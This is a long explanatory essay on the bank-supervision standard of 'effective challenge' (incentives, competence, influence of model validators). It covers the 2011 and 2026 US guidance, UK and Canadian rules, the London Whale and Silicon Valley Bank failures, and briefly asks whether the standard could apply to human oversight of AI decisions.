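# Effective challenge as a standard for human oversight of AI decisions

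## What is effective challenge, and why did bank supervisors ask for it?

Effective challenge is a standard for judging the people who check a calculation an organisation relies on. US bank supervisors adopted it in 2011 for the mathematical models banks use to grant loans, value securities and decide how much capital to hold. A bank often depends on a calculation that only a few specialists understand, and most of them either built it or earn money from its results, so the bank names someone to check it. That person may complete every form on time and never find a fault, or may find one that the bank then ignores. Supervisors needed a way to distinguish these checks from effective ones.

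The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, jointly issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The guidance describes effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The checkers must want to find faults, be able to find them, and have enough influence in the bank to get them corrected.

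### Models and how they go wrong

A credit score is a familiar example of a model's output. It predicts how someone will behave as a borrower, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. According to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), companies calculate the score from the person's credit report using a formula called a scoring model, and lenders use the result to decide whether to offer a mortgage and at what interest rate.

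The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. They divided a model into input, processing and reporting components. For the credit score, these are the borrower's payment history, the formula and the number that reaches the loan officer. A method whose inputs are expert judgement still counts, provided its output is a quantity. The OCC later explained to its examiners in *Model Risk Management* (2021) that a spreadsheet that only adds up columns is not a model, because it applies fixed rules and estimates nothing.

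Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs, and the agencies traced it to two sources. The first is a faulty model. A scoring formula might contain a coding error, or its builders might have fitted it to borrowers who do not resemble the bank's own applicants. The second is misuse of a sound model. For example, a bank might take a score that predicts well for credit-card customers and use it for small-business loans, where it has no grounds to trust the score. Misuse can also happen without anyone deciding to change how the model is used, when the economy turns and customers start to behave differently. Testing only the mathematics will miss both kinds of misuse, because the formula itself has not changed.

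The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which failed in 1998, shows how much can depend on a single assumption. In a typical trade the fund bought corporate bonds and bet against US Treasury bonds as a hedge, which works as long as the two move together. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) cites figures from an earlier study by the economist Philippe Jorion. The fund assumed a correlation of about 96%, which implied a monthly volatility of about 8.1% for the position. At a correlation of 90% the volatility would have been 13.6%, and at 85% it would have been 19.2%, more than double the fund's figure. The actual correlation had been as low as 75% in 1992, so anyone with the historical data and a reason to look could have questioned the assumption.

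Model validators look for such things by checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for three kinds of work. Validators examine the model's design and the evidence behind it, including the choice of data and variables. They keep monitoring the model in use, because products, customers and markets change. They also compare its outputs with what later happened, such as the defaults a credit score predicted with the actual defaults. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolves them. The agencies wanted this work to continue especially in good times, when estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic.

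### Who does the checking

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each supervises banks with a different type of legal charter, and state agencies also supervise some banks. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* distinguishes supervision from regulation, which sets the rules. Because rules cannot anticipate every risk, supervisors also assess how well a bank manages the risks it takes. Agency employees called examiners do this by inspecting banks and judging their controls. They can require a bank to take corrective action, but they do not run it. A national bank generally gets a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*, and the competence of its management is one of the main subjects.

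Examiners cannot rebuild every model in every bank, and the agencies never meant them to. John Dugan, then head of the OCC, said that "banks validate, and supervisors supervise" in the OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Underscores Bank Responsibility for Model Validation* (2006). Examiners took advice from the agency's quantitative experts but made the final judgement themselves. In practice, much of that judgement was therefore about the quality of the bank's own checkers, so a standard for checkers was useful.

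Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". *Corporate governance* (2026), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets standards for bank supervisors, describes the first line as the business line, which owns the risk it takes on and manages it day to day. The second line consists of risk management staff, who are independent of the business and measure and report risk across the whole bank, and the compliance staff who work alongside them. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance that the arrangement as a whole is effective.

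For the credit score, the lending department would own the model and answer for its use. Independent risk staff would do most of the effective challenge. They would organise the validation, and the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted them to have authority to restrict the model's use. Internal audit would assess the validators rather than repeat their work, checking whether they were objective, competent and of sufficient standing, and whether they had "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies".

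### From validation to challenge

By 2011, the OCC had been concerned about models for more than a decade. *Model Validation* (2000), its bulletin to all national banks, reported several cases in which decision makers had relied on wrong prices or exposure estimates, or had read too much into a model's results, seriously damaging the bank's profits and reputation. In many more cases, banks had escaped large losses only by luck. The OCC asked banks to have independent people review a model's logic, to compare the model with others, and to compare its predictions with later events. Under the best practice it described, validators documented their tests before a model went into use, and internal audit verified that no model was used without the validators' formal approval. The OCC said purchased models needed checking too, even if they had already survived in the market. Banks that validated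 vendors' models often found material errors in them. On the day it published the bulletin, the OCC (2000) announced that a look at validation had become part of every examination.

These requirements did not prevent the financial crisis later that decade. Brown and colleagues argue that blind faith in poorly specified models contributed significantly to it. Their main example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to estimate how far losses on many loans would coincide, and so to value securities built from pools of debt. The formula treated the correlation between those losses as constant. Brown and colleagues quote a 2009 magazine article by the journalist Felix Salmon, who reported that investment banks regularly asked the Stanford finance scholar Darrell Duffie to explain the formula, and that Duffie warned them every time against using it for valuation or risk management.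 In May 2005, after a downgrade of General Motors' debt, hedges based on the formula moved the wrong way and slightly increased traders' losses, but banks kept using it.

The same paper compares banks' estimates of their own capital needs with their later losses. Banks typically set these estimates so that the chance of failing within a year would be around 0.05%. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates before the crisis, four later lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in their worst year. Supervisors had not put the models behind these estimates through any standard formal review, because banks treated the models as internal tools.

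The crisis may have prompted the 2011 guidance, but the agencies were vague about its origins. In *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the bulletin that carried the new guidance to national banks, the OCC credited a decade of supervisory experience and industry practice and did not name the crisis. Brown and colleagues present the guidance as a direct result of the crisis, and the timing fits, but they were consultants who built and validated models for a living and had some professional interest in that conclusion. The agencies did clearly widen the subject. They kept validation at the core and added the development, use and governance of models, with effective challenge as a guiding principle throughout. Bankers commonly call the text SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The FDIC later adopted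 nearly the same wording in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

Banks spent heavily in response. Brown and colleagues reported that by 2015, validating one model took four to eight weeks, and model risk groups were approaching the size of the groups that built the models. In a casual survey of about two dozen large banks, roughly half the heads of model risk reported directly to the chief risk officer. This is evidence that the checkers had gained standing, but not that models had become safer. Brown and colleagues thought it far from clear that the new arrangements were sufficient.

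### Incentives, competence and influence

People who gain from a model's answer have little reason to question it. The Federal Reserve and OCC made this point about a model's users, who know the business, see the results every day and sometimes raise good objections. But users tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they are less likely to dispute a result that favours them. The agencies therefore made incentives a condition of effective challenge. They wanted distance between a model's challengers and its developers, pay that depends on the quality of the validation, and a culture that encourages questions. Independence was the main support for this condition, though the agencies called it "not an end in itself" and wanted supervisors and banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation work, provided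 an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

Competence means both technical skill and familiarity with the line of business, since a validator who knows statistics but not lending may overlook a misuse that a loan officer would spot. Validators will need to learn a good deal from the developer, but they cannot judge the model on the developer's word alone.

Reviewers need influence for their findings to lead to corrections. The agencies said this influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior management. They also said outsiders could recognise it by a pattern of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation.

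Each condition is of little use without the others. Duffie, in Salmon's account, had the knowledge and no obvious stake in the trades, but an outside professor has no authority over a trading floor, and his warnings changed nothing. The head of a trading desk understands the model and has the power to alter it, but may lack an incentive to alter it in the right direction. The OCC had warned in 2000 that a modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates could shrink a bank's reported exposure or raise the reported value of its derivatives, and so hide trading losses or a breach of risk limits from senior managers. An independent committee of senior people may have the authority to stop a model but not the competence to tell when it should. The OCC noticed that decision makers often mistook a model's risk estimate for the worst that could happen, which it never is. A committee that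 makes this mistake will approve whatever the modellers bring, or refuse things more or less at random.

The agencies set no scale or minimum for any of the three. They left banks and examiners to judge how much independence is enough and how many corrected models make a pattern.

### Why the standard might suit AI

People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a problem much like the one in banks. Many of those rules require a human check, but the person assigned to check may be unable to change anything. That person may not know enough to see that an output is wrong, may have good reason not to delay the work, or may lack the authority to stop the system. Requiring only that a human be present does not address any of these gaps, which correspond closely to competence, incentives and influence.

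Effective challenge is an imperfect fit for human oversight of AI. In banks it is a system-level challenge, in which a validator spends weeks checking a whole model and asks whether the bank should use it, change it or limit it. Many people who oversee AI do case-level review instead, accepting or rejecting one output or proposed action at a time, sometimes within seconds. The 2011 guidance also covered only models with quantitative outputs, whereas many AI systems now write text or take actions. When the US agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, they kept effective challenge but excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out series of actions. For those systems, the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* leaves each bank to work out suitable controls under its own risk management practices.

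The banks that know this standard best have no supervisory text that applies it to the newest AI systems, and most organisations that use these systems are not banks. It is an open question whether assessing the overseers' incentives, competence and influence can show that they are able to find an AI system's errors and get them corrected.

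## How did supervisors judge whether a challenge was real?

An examiner who reads a bank's policy promising independent, skilled and influential validators learns only what the bank intends. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC therefore pointed to other evidence: how clearly the bank documents its reviews, what problems objective people have found in its models, and what managers did about those problems. In its 2021 handbook, the OCC turned these ideas into examination steps. It told examiners to read a sample of validation reports, check what had happened to the findings, and rate the bank's management of model risk as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak.

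### Evidence for each condition

To judge independence, an examiner can start by asking what the validator stands to gain or lose from the verdict. The Federal Reserve and OCC generally wanted validators to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. A separate reporting line helps, since a validator who works for the head of lending may hesitate to reject the lending department's model. But a validator with a separate boss can still have a stake. If a bonus depends on finishing thirty reports by December, any serious finding could cost the validator money by causing arguments and delays. The OCC therefore told examiners to consider whether validators' pay and performance reviews rewarded "the degree of critical, unbiased review".

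The agencies preferred to judge independence by actions and outcomes, which left room for small banks, where the few people who understand a model may sit in one department. It also let examiners question independence at a bank with a perfect organisation chart, since a chart does not show every problem. The OCC gave the example of the people who lead development and validation, who usually have very similar technical skills and so tend to consult each other informally, which could jeopardise the independence of both groups. Validators do need to ask developers how a model works, but the handbook gives no guidance on how much contact is too much.

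Competence is easier to check from documents, up to a point. Examiners compared the validators' expertise with the complexity of the bank's models and looked for "a significant degree of familiarity" with the business that used them. They also considered whether the bank had enough trained staff, whether the work would stop if one employee left, and whether specialists could explain a model to the board in nontechnical terms.

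The rule that developers must never be the sole source of information about a model also tests validators' competence, since a validator who cannot work without the developer's account has little basis for challenging it. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted documentation good enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limits and its key assumptions. Where a vendor keeps its code secret, they suggested that validators change the inputs and see how the outputs change, or compare the outputs with those of other models. A bank could hire outside validators, but it had to name someone inside who could understand and evaluate their work. For AI models, the OCC asked examiners to discuss with managers whether the bank's own staff knew how the models reached their decisions, and it wanted a thorough understanding for decisions as important as who gets a loan.

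To judge influence, examiners first looked at formal powers, such as whether validators could take their findings to more senior people and whether risk staff could restrict a model's use. The OCC also looked at access to the board or its committees, and it said risk staff's duties included reporting their disagreements with the business to senior management and the board. This means a head of lending cannot end a dispute simply by outranking the validator.

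A power that nobody has ever used is weak evidence of real challenge, though. A pattern of models being changed because of validation, which the Federal Reserve and OCC described in 2011, is better evidence, and examiners could use the handbook to look for it. They checked whether the bank tracked its validators' findings and dealt with them promptly, and whether senior managers and the board had reviewed the corrections.

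The exceptions a bank allows are also evidence of whether its challenge is real. Risk staff could let a bank use a model temporarily before validation was complete, but the agencies wanted other controls in place, such as a deadline for the validation and limits on the model's use. The OCC suggested that model risk reports include the number of models with temporary exemptions, the number with overdue validations and the number in use with no validation. If those numbers stay high year after year, the validators have little power in practice to stop a model, even if they have the formal authority.

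### Why a bank could not leave challenge to its users

The Federal Reserve and OCC saw some value in complaints from the people who use a bank's models every day, because developers then have to explain and justify a model's assumptions. But the agencies thought this criticism might be weak. Users have a narrow interest in their own results, and they may also expect a correction to hurt their business line or think that any change will be expensive or difficult.

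The more serious problem is that users mostly complain about the errors that hurt them. A lending manager whose pay rises with the volume of loans will protest when the credit score turns down a good customer, but will book the loan and have no reason to look further when it approves a bad one. The bank will therefore hear about many of the good customers it wrongly rejects and few of the bad ones it wrongly approves, though the bad loans lose it money. If the developers respond only to complaints, they will gradually make the score more lenient. Users may also conclude that a model carries little risk because its results have looked favourable so far. The agencies therefore told banks to examine the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from people outside the business line as well.

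### The rule on overrides

Users also challenge a model when they override it, which means ignoring, altering or reversing its output. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant whose credit score falls below the cutoff. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected overrides with virtually any model, and told banks to document them, evaluate the reasons for them, and track how they turned out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is often a sign that the model needs revision or redevelopment.

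Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants in a year whom the bank's scoring formula would have rejected. The bank records the officers' reasons and finds that most of the 200 were seasonal businesses whose accounts look empty in winter. Two years later, these borrowers have repaid as reliably as those the formula approved. The officers were right, and the bank has learned that its formula lacks a variable for seasonal income. If the 200 had instead defaulted at three times the usual rate, the officers would probably have been at fault, and their recorded reasons might show whether they had misjudged the businesses or were just trying to make more loans.

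The rule thus turns many single decisions into evidence that can be used to challenge the whole model. It also partly corrects for the bias in users' complaints, because someone other than the loan officer can see that the officer overrides only rejections. The OCC told examiners to consider whether both the overrides and the bank's own assessment of their rate were reasonable. It also described limits on management overrides as a way to keep managers within the risks the board had accepted.

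The agencies named no normal override rate, and it is hard to see how they could have, because a low rate may mean either that the model is good or that staff have stopped checking it. The 2011 rule covers overrides that people made but gives little guidance on those they should have made.

### What examiners read

Much of an examination under the 2021 handbook consisted of reviewing documents, and the minutes of the board and its committees were among the more revealing. The OCC wanted the minutes to be detailed enough to show whether directors knew the relevant facts, understood the risks of the models, deliberated on significant issues, acted independently and challenged the analysis when necessary. Minutes that record only the approval of a report show none of this. A bank can also write good minutes of a poor discussion, so the handbook described minutes as something that "can provide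 evidence" of oversight.

Examiners also relied on internal audit's assessment of the validators. The auditors tested the validators' work and checked that it was done on time. They needed enough modelling expertise to do so, and auditors who had helped validate models could not help assess the overall framework. The OCC asked examiners to assess the auditors' qualifications. Each layer of review depends on the layer above it being able to recognise good work.

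Small banks could not always afford the layers. In some, one manager ran both development and validation, and the OCC accepted this if the bank added controls, such as a procedure for disagreements. In the OCC's example, developers and validators who cannot agree take the dispute to a management committee, which decides by vote. If their shared manager sits on the committee, he or she typically does not vote. This recusal keeps the person with the conflict of interest from settling the most important disputes, provided someone is willing to raise them. The validators are still not independent, because they and the developers work for the same manager.

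The handbook ends with a long questionnaire that has columns for a yes or no answer, supporting documents and comments. A "no" may indicate higher risk, but one question is whether validators have any responsibility for the model and any stake in the verdict, and "yes" is the worrying answer to that. An examiner who counted answers without understanding the subject would score that question backwards.

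### Two validation units with the same chart

An invented example shows how much the record can add. Ashdown and Millbrook are banks of the same size. Each has eight validators under a head of validation who reports to the chief risk officer, and none of them earns anything from lending. The banks' policies are almost identically worded, and each unit validated 40 models in the past two years. Both use a credit score built from data on credit-card customers, and both have started to apply it to small businesses.

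Ashdown's validators report finding no evidence that the score works for small businesses. The lending department disagrees, and the head of validation takes the dispute to the risk committee. The committee caps the size of loans that depend on the score until the developers rebuild it with suitable data. Over the two years, validation led the bank to change or restrict eleven models and withdraw one more. The validators lost one of the three disputes that reached the committee, and the minutes record the reason.

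Millbrook's validators receive bonuses that depend on delivering reports by the scheduled date. They write the same sentence about small businesses, the lending department replies that it accepts the risk, and the validators close the finding. All 40 models pass. The bank corrects a lot of documentation but changes no model, and no dispute reaches the committee.

An examiner who compared the charts would give the two units the same mark, but the record shows that only Ashdown passes. Both units found the fault, so competence does not explain the difference, at least in this case. Millbrook's validators lacked the influence to get the fault corrected, and their bonuses gave them a reason not to try.

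Eleven altered models is not a target, however, because a bank with excellent models will need few changes, and a unit that knows examiners count changes can demand trivial ones. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that models should have been "appropriately changed", so somebody has to read the cases to judge whether the changes were appropriate. A clean record like Millbrook's is ambiguous until the examiner compares the models' forecasts with what happened. If the 40 models predicted losses well, the validators may have had little else to find, but if losses kept exceeding the forecasts, the validators either missed the faults or let them pass.

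### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, and the OCC rescinded its 2021 handbook. Effective challenge remains, but the agencies removed most of the evidence that examiners could use to recognise it.

| Subject | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve and OCC, with the FDIC, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
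| Independence | No stake in the verdict; separate reporting lines may help | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Validators' pay | Should reward critical, unbiased review | Absent, apart from a general mention of conflicts of interest and misaligned incentives |
| Competence | Technical skill and familiarity with the business | Appropriate expertise; familiarity with the business is absent |
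| Developers as a source | Important, but never the sole source | Absent |
| Influence | Authority to challenge, escalate and restrict use | Standing and influence to bring about change |
| Pattern of actual changes | May demonstrate influence | Absent |
| Challenge from users | Useful, but often weak and one-sided | Useful; the warning is absent |
| Overrides | Record reasons, track results, treat a high rate or consistent improvement as a warning | Absent |
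| Internal audit | Assesses the validators' objectivity, competence and standing | Generally assesses whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Force | Banks should conform to the principles | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

The new text drops both the override rule and the pattern-of-changes test. It does not use the word "override". The closest equivalent is the "overlay", an adjustment that a bank makes to a model's output to compensate for a known weakness. Banks may still compare a model's estimates with later results, but the agencies no longer ask them to check whether the people who disagreed with the model were right. The agencies define effective challenge as the work of objective experts who "effect appropriate changes", but they no longer mention past changes as evidence that the experts can do so.

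On independence, the Federal Reserve and OCC, together with the FDIC, wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This resembles the earlier preference for actions and outcomes over reporting lines, but in 2011 the agencies also listed some of the actions and outcomes they meant.

The new text also gives validators less power to delay a model. In 2011 the agencies allowed banks to use a model before full validation if, for example, there was too little data to test it. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as a possible reason. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations and may restrict its use. But the business line, which the validators are supposed to check, is the one that declares the need urgent.

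The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but a footnote allows for action if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or "unsafe or unsound practices".

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a generative chatbot that advises them. The OCC had been more cautious about AI in its handbook, where it noted that AI outputs are not always quantitative and said that a bank should manage a system's risk according to the function it supported, whether or not the system counted as a model. In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks'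 use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Was the change an improvement?

Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and that many people thought it overly prescriptive yet unclear in important places. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by Orrick, another law firm, describes heavy spending on regular validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. It says the guidance was applied more strictly than its writers had intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases the revision on fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and on the wish to fit model risk management to each bank's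 risks.

This criticism has some merit. A bank that spends weeks on a minor model has less time for an important one, and validators who write for examiners may produce long reports with few findings. In the invented example, Millbrook would have done well under an examiner who worked through a checklist of structures. But law firms that advise banks are likely to hear more about the burden of supervision than about the faults it caught. The OCC's bulletin and the Federal Reserve's letter give no figures or examples of the burden.

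The complaint about form is also a fair objection to some of the deleted passages, such as the fixed validation cycles and lists of audit tasks, but a poor one to the override rule and the pattern-of-changes test, which concerned results and would have distinguished Ashdown from Millbrook. The agencies now say that a review must be rigorous and effective, but an examiner has to establish whether it is, and the new text offers few signs to look for. A careful examiner can still ask for the record of findings and changes, but a bank that has not kept one can point out that the guidance doesn't mention it.

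Validators may also lose some influence inside the bank. Previously, a head of validation who was losing an argument could warn that an examiner would see the unresolved finding. That warning carries less weight now that supervisors no longer criticize banks for not complying with the guidance. The size of the effect will depend on how readily supervisors use their remaining power over unsafe practices. It may be too early to judge, because the guidance has been in force for less than eight months.

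The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to assess. Detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be obsolete, and the 2011 tests relied on a numerical output that validators could compare with later events. But in 2011 the agencies also told banks that if a new model could not yet be validated properly, they should say so in reports to its users and to senior managers, and add other controls to compensate for the uncertainty. They also wanted "a rigorous control process" for qualitative methods outside their definition of a model. The agencies could have extended either principle to generative AI without settling how to validate it.

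### Britain and Canada

Supervisors elsewhere have kept more of the older approach. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks, building societies and large investment firms approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It requires validators to provide "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge", take no part in development and have no stake in whether a model is approved. A bank can secure this independence with separate reporting lines and incentives, or it can have an independent party review the test results.

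The British text is firmer than either American one about who must act on a finding. Whoever approves a model must ensure that the bank carries out the validators' recommendations, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole system. Banks assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and report the shortcomings to their boards. The Prudential Regulation Authority also wants independent review of the adjustments that banks make to a model's output, which partly overlaps with the old override rule. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text could fall within it. According to the regulator's summary page, *SS1/23* (2023), the principles apply to models "regardless of technology".

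Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has widened its rules while the US agencies narrowed theirs. OSFI's new *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks, whereas the 2017 version was only for deposit-taking institutions. *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), a note by the law firm Torys, explains that the new version applies to every model an institution uses, whatever its source or purpose. OSFI's *Backgrounder* mentions both traditional actuarial models and AI. When institutions complained during the consultation that the definition of a model was too broad, OSFI replied that it had left it broad on purpose, and that institutions should match their effort to each model's risk rating.

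## Where did challenge fail in banks, and which condition was missing?

Ashdown and Millbrook are invented cases, which makes them easy to tell apart. Real failures usually mix several weaknesses. One of the best documented occurred at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, nine months after the 2011 guidance came out. A separate group of reviewers approved a model that halved the reported risk of a portfolio that later lost more than $6 billion.

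### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. One trader's positions grew so large that people in the market called him the London Whale. The bank's own task force published an account of the portfolio's losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March. The task force was judging its own employer, and JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the task force's findings, warned that regulators and others might view the facts differently.

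Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan set the estimate at the 95% level, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose less than $100 million on 95 days out of 100. The figure does not show how large the loss could be on the other five. Banks set limits on VaR, and a trading desk that exceeds its limit has to shrink its positions or get permission to keep them.

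In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the investment office over its limit of $95 million, and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The office was already preparing a new model. A trader who thought the existing one overstated the portfolio's risk had asked a quantitative analyst in London to build a replacement, and new international capital rules gave the office another reason to want one. The analyst reported to that trader and had never built a VaR model before. This was a poor arrangement, but effective challenge allows for developers with a stake in the result and relies on reviewers to compensate.

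The reviewers belonged to JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was not part of the investment office and which the bank called "independent" in its 2012 slides, the *CIO Task Force Update*. But the group's tests were thin. A back-test compares a model's daily VaR with the gains and losses that followed, and a full one would have needed about a year of earlier data on the portfolio's positions. The analyst said the office did not have the data, and the reviewers accepted a comparison over some of the days in a two-month period. They could also see that many of the derivatives rarely traded. The same price therefore appeared for several days running, which made the derivatives look less volatile than they were. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste the data from one to the next.

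The review also had a deadline. On 23 January the trader emailed the analyst to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers, according to the task force findings in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. That month, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the bank's chief risk officer raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January, "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model, according to the slides. Senior managers were therefore already counting on a model that the reviewers had not yet approved, and a refusal would have put the bank back over its limit within days. The reviewers approved the model on 30 January. The task force found some evidence that the pressure had hurried them and might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

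The approval came with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but the office never did. One of the spreadsheets contained an error that nobody noticed until after the losses. To measure how much a default rate had moved in a day, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so a rise from 100 to 110 came out as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not work out how much of the fall in VaR the error explained.

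The bank used the new model for its figures from 27 January, and the investment office's VaR fell that day from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then tripled the portfolio's net size, from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. On 13 April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million. Four weeks later it went back to the old model, corrected the figure to $129 million and disclosed losses of about $2 billion. The losses passed $6 billion by the end of the year.

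The model does not explain the whole loss. The old model's VaR of $132 million was also far below the $6 billion loss, and keeping that model would only have shown that the office was still over its limit. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly responded by raising the limits or ignoring the breaches. When a different measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, one of the office's own risk managers wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The office questioned that measure while pressing for one that made its risk look smaller. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned of this kind of one-sided criticism in 2011.

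### Which condition JPMorgan's reviewers lacked

A lack of competence explains some of the failure. A more thorough reviewer would probably have caught the faulty formula, or at least refused to rely on such a short back-test. But the reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and asked the office to replace them. They either lacked the influence to make approval depend on the replacement or chose not to use the influence they had. Approval "subject to automation" has the same effect as unconditional approval if the reviewer cannot withdraw it later.

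The reviewers' incentives are harder to judge. They gained nothing directly from the trades, and judged by an organisation chart, they would have met this condition. But approval would have pleased the traders and solved a problem for the chief executive, while refusal would have meant defending a delay to people far senior to them.

The investment office also had its own risk managers, who could have challenged the trades themselves. According to the task force, some of them did not feel independent enough to question the office's practices, and the office's risk committee met infrequently. A new chief risk officer joined the office in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders built the positions. All three conditions were weak among the people closest to the trades.

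Supervisors also missed the problem, partly because they never looked closely. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes three examinations of JPMorgan's investment office that never took place. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned to examine the office's trading in 2008 and its governance and risk management in 2010, and another Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination in 2009. The New York staff had too few people and too many other priorities, and when the Reserve Bank reorganised its JPMorgan team in 2011, it lost much of what the earlier team knew about the office. It also didn't discuss these concerns with the OCC as it should have. The OIG said that nobody can know whether an examination would have found the weaknesses. It also recommended checking whether the New York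 staff needed more people with expertise in market risk and modelling.

JPMorgan's remedies were mainly about influence. The board's review committee recommended that hiring or firing the chief risk officer require directors' agreement, that directors receive more systematic reports on model risk and model approval, and that they make clear what "capabilities, stature, and independence" they expect of risk staff. The board also cut Dimon's pay for 2012 by about half, to $11.5 million. Even after the losses, the bank earned a record $21.3 billion that year.

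### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and most of the money was above the federal insurance limit. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how deposits grew rapidly while interest rates were low, and how the bank put much of the money into long-term securities. When rates rise, such securities lose value because new ones pay more. In March 2023 the bank sold securities at a loss, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed it.

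SVB had a model for this risk, which estimated how far the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities would fall if interest rates rose. The result depends heavily on how long depositors stay. A deposit that stays at a low interest rate becomes more valuable to the bank as market rates rise, which offsets part of the loss on the securities.

Suppose a bank has $100 of securities, $90 of deposits and $10 of its own capital, and the securities lose 5% of their value, or $5, when rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes that its depositors will leave fairly soon, the benefit from the deposits might be 2% of their value, or $1.80. Its estimated loss is then $3.20, nearly a third of its capital. If it assumes that they will stay about twice as long, the benefit is $3.60 and the estimated loss falls to $1.40, even though the bank holds the same securities.

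SVB's model had shown the bank exceeding its long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, just after rates had started to rise, managers changed the model to assume that deposits would last longer, instead of selling securities or hedging them. They relied on a consultant's study and the bank's own analysis. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found the change poorly supported. The deposits had grown too recently to provide much history, the customers were unusual, and rising rates generally make depositors leave sooner.

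The bank treated the risk of a run in much the same way. After failing its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, it adopted less conservative assumptions. It also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, because managers were more worried that falling rates would hurt profits. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the reviewers' conclusion that in both cases the bank had changed its assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured".

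Several people at SVB could have objected to the model change. The chief risk officer was the obvious one, but the post was vacant for about eight months in 2022. Validators could have asked for evidence that the deposits would stay, and internal audit could have asked whether the validators had done so. The directors could have asked why a measure that had breached its limits for years had improved when the bank's holdings had not. Some of these people may have lacked competence, but the directors' question required no mathematics. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns and included no measure of risk, so those with the most power had little incentive to ask. The old model had shown breaches for years and the bank had not fixed the mismatch, which suggests that influence had been missing for a long time.

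### What SVB's supervisors saw

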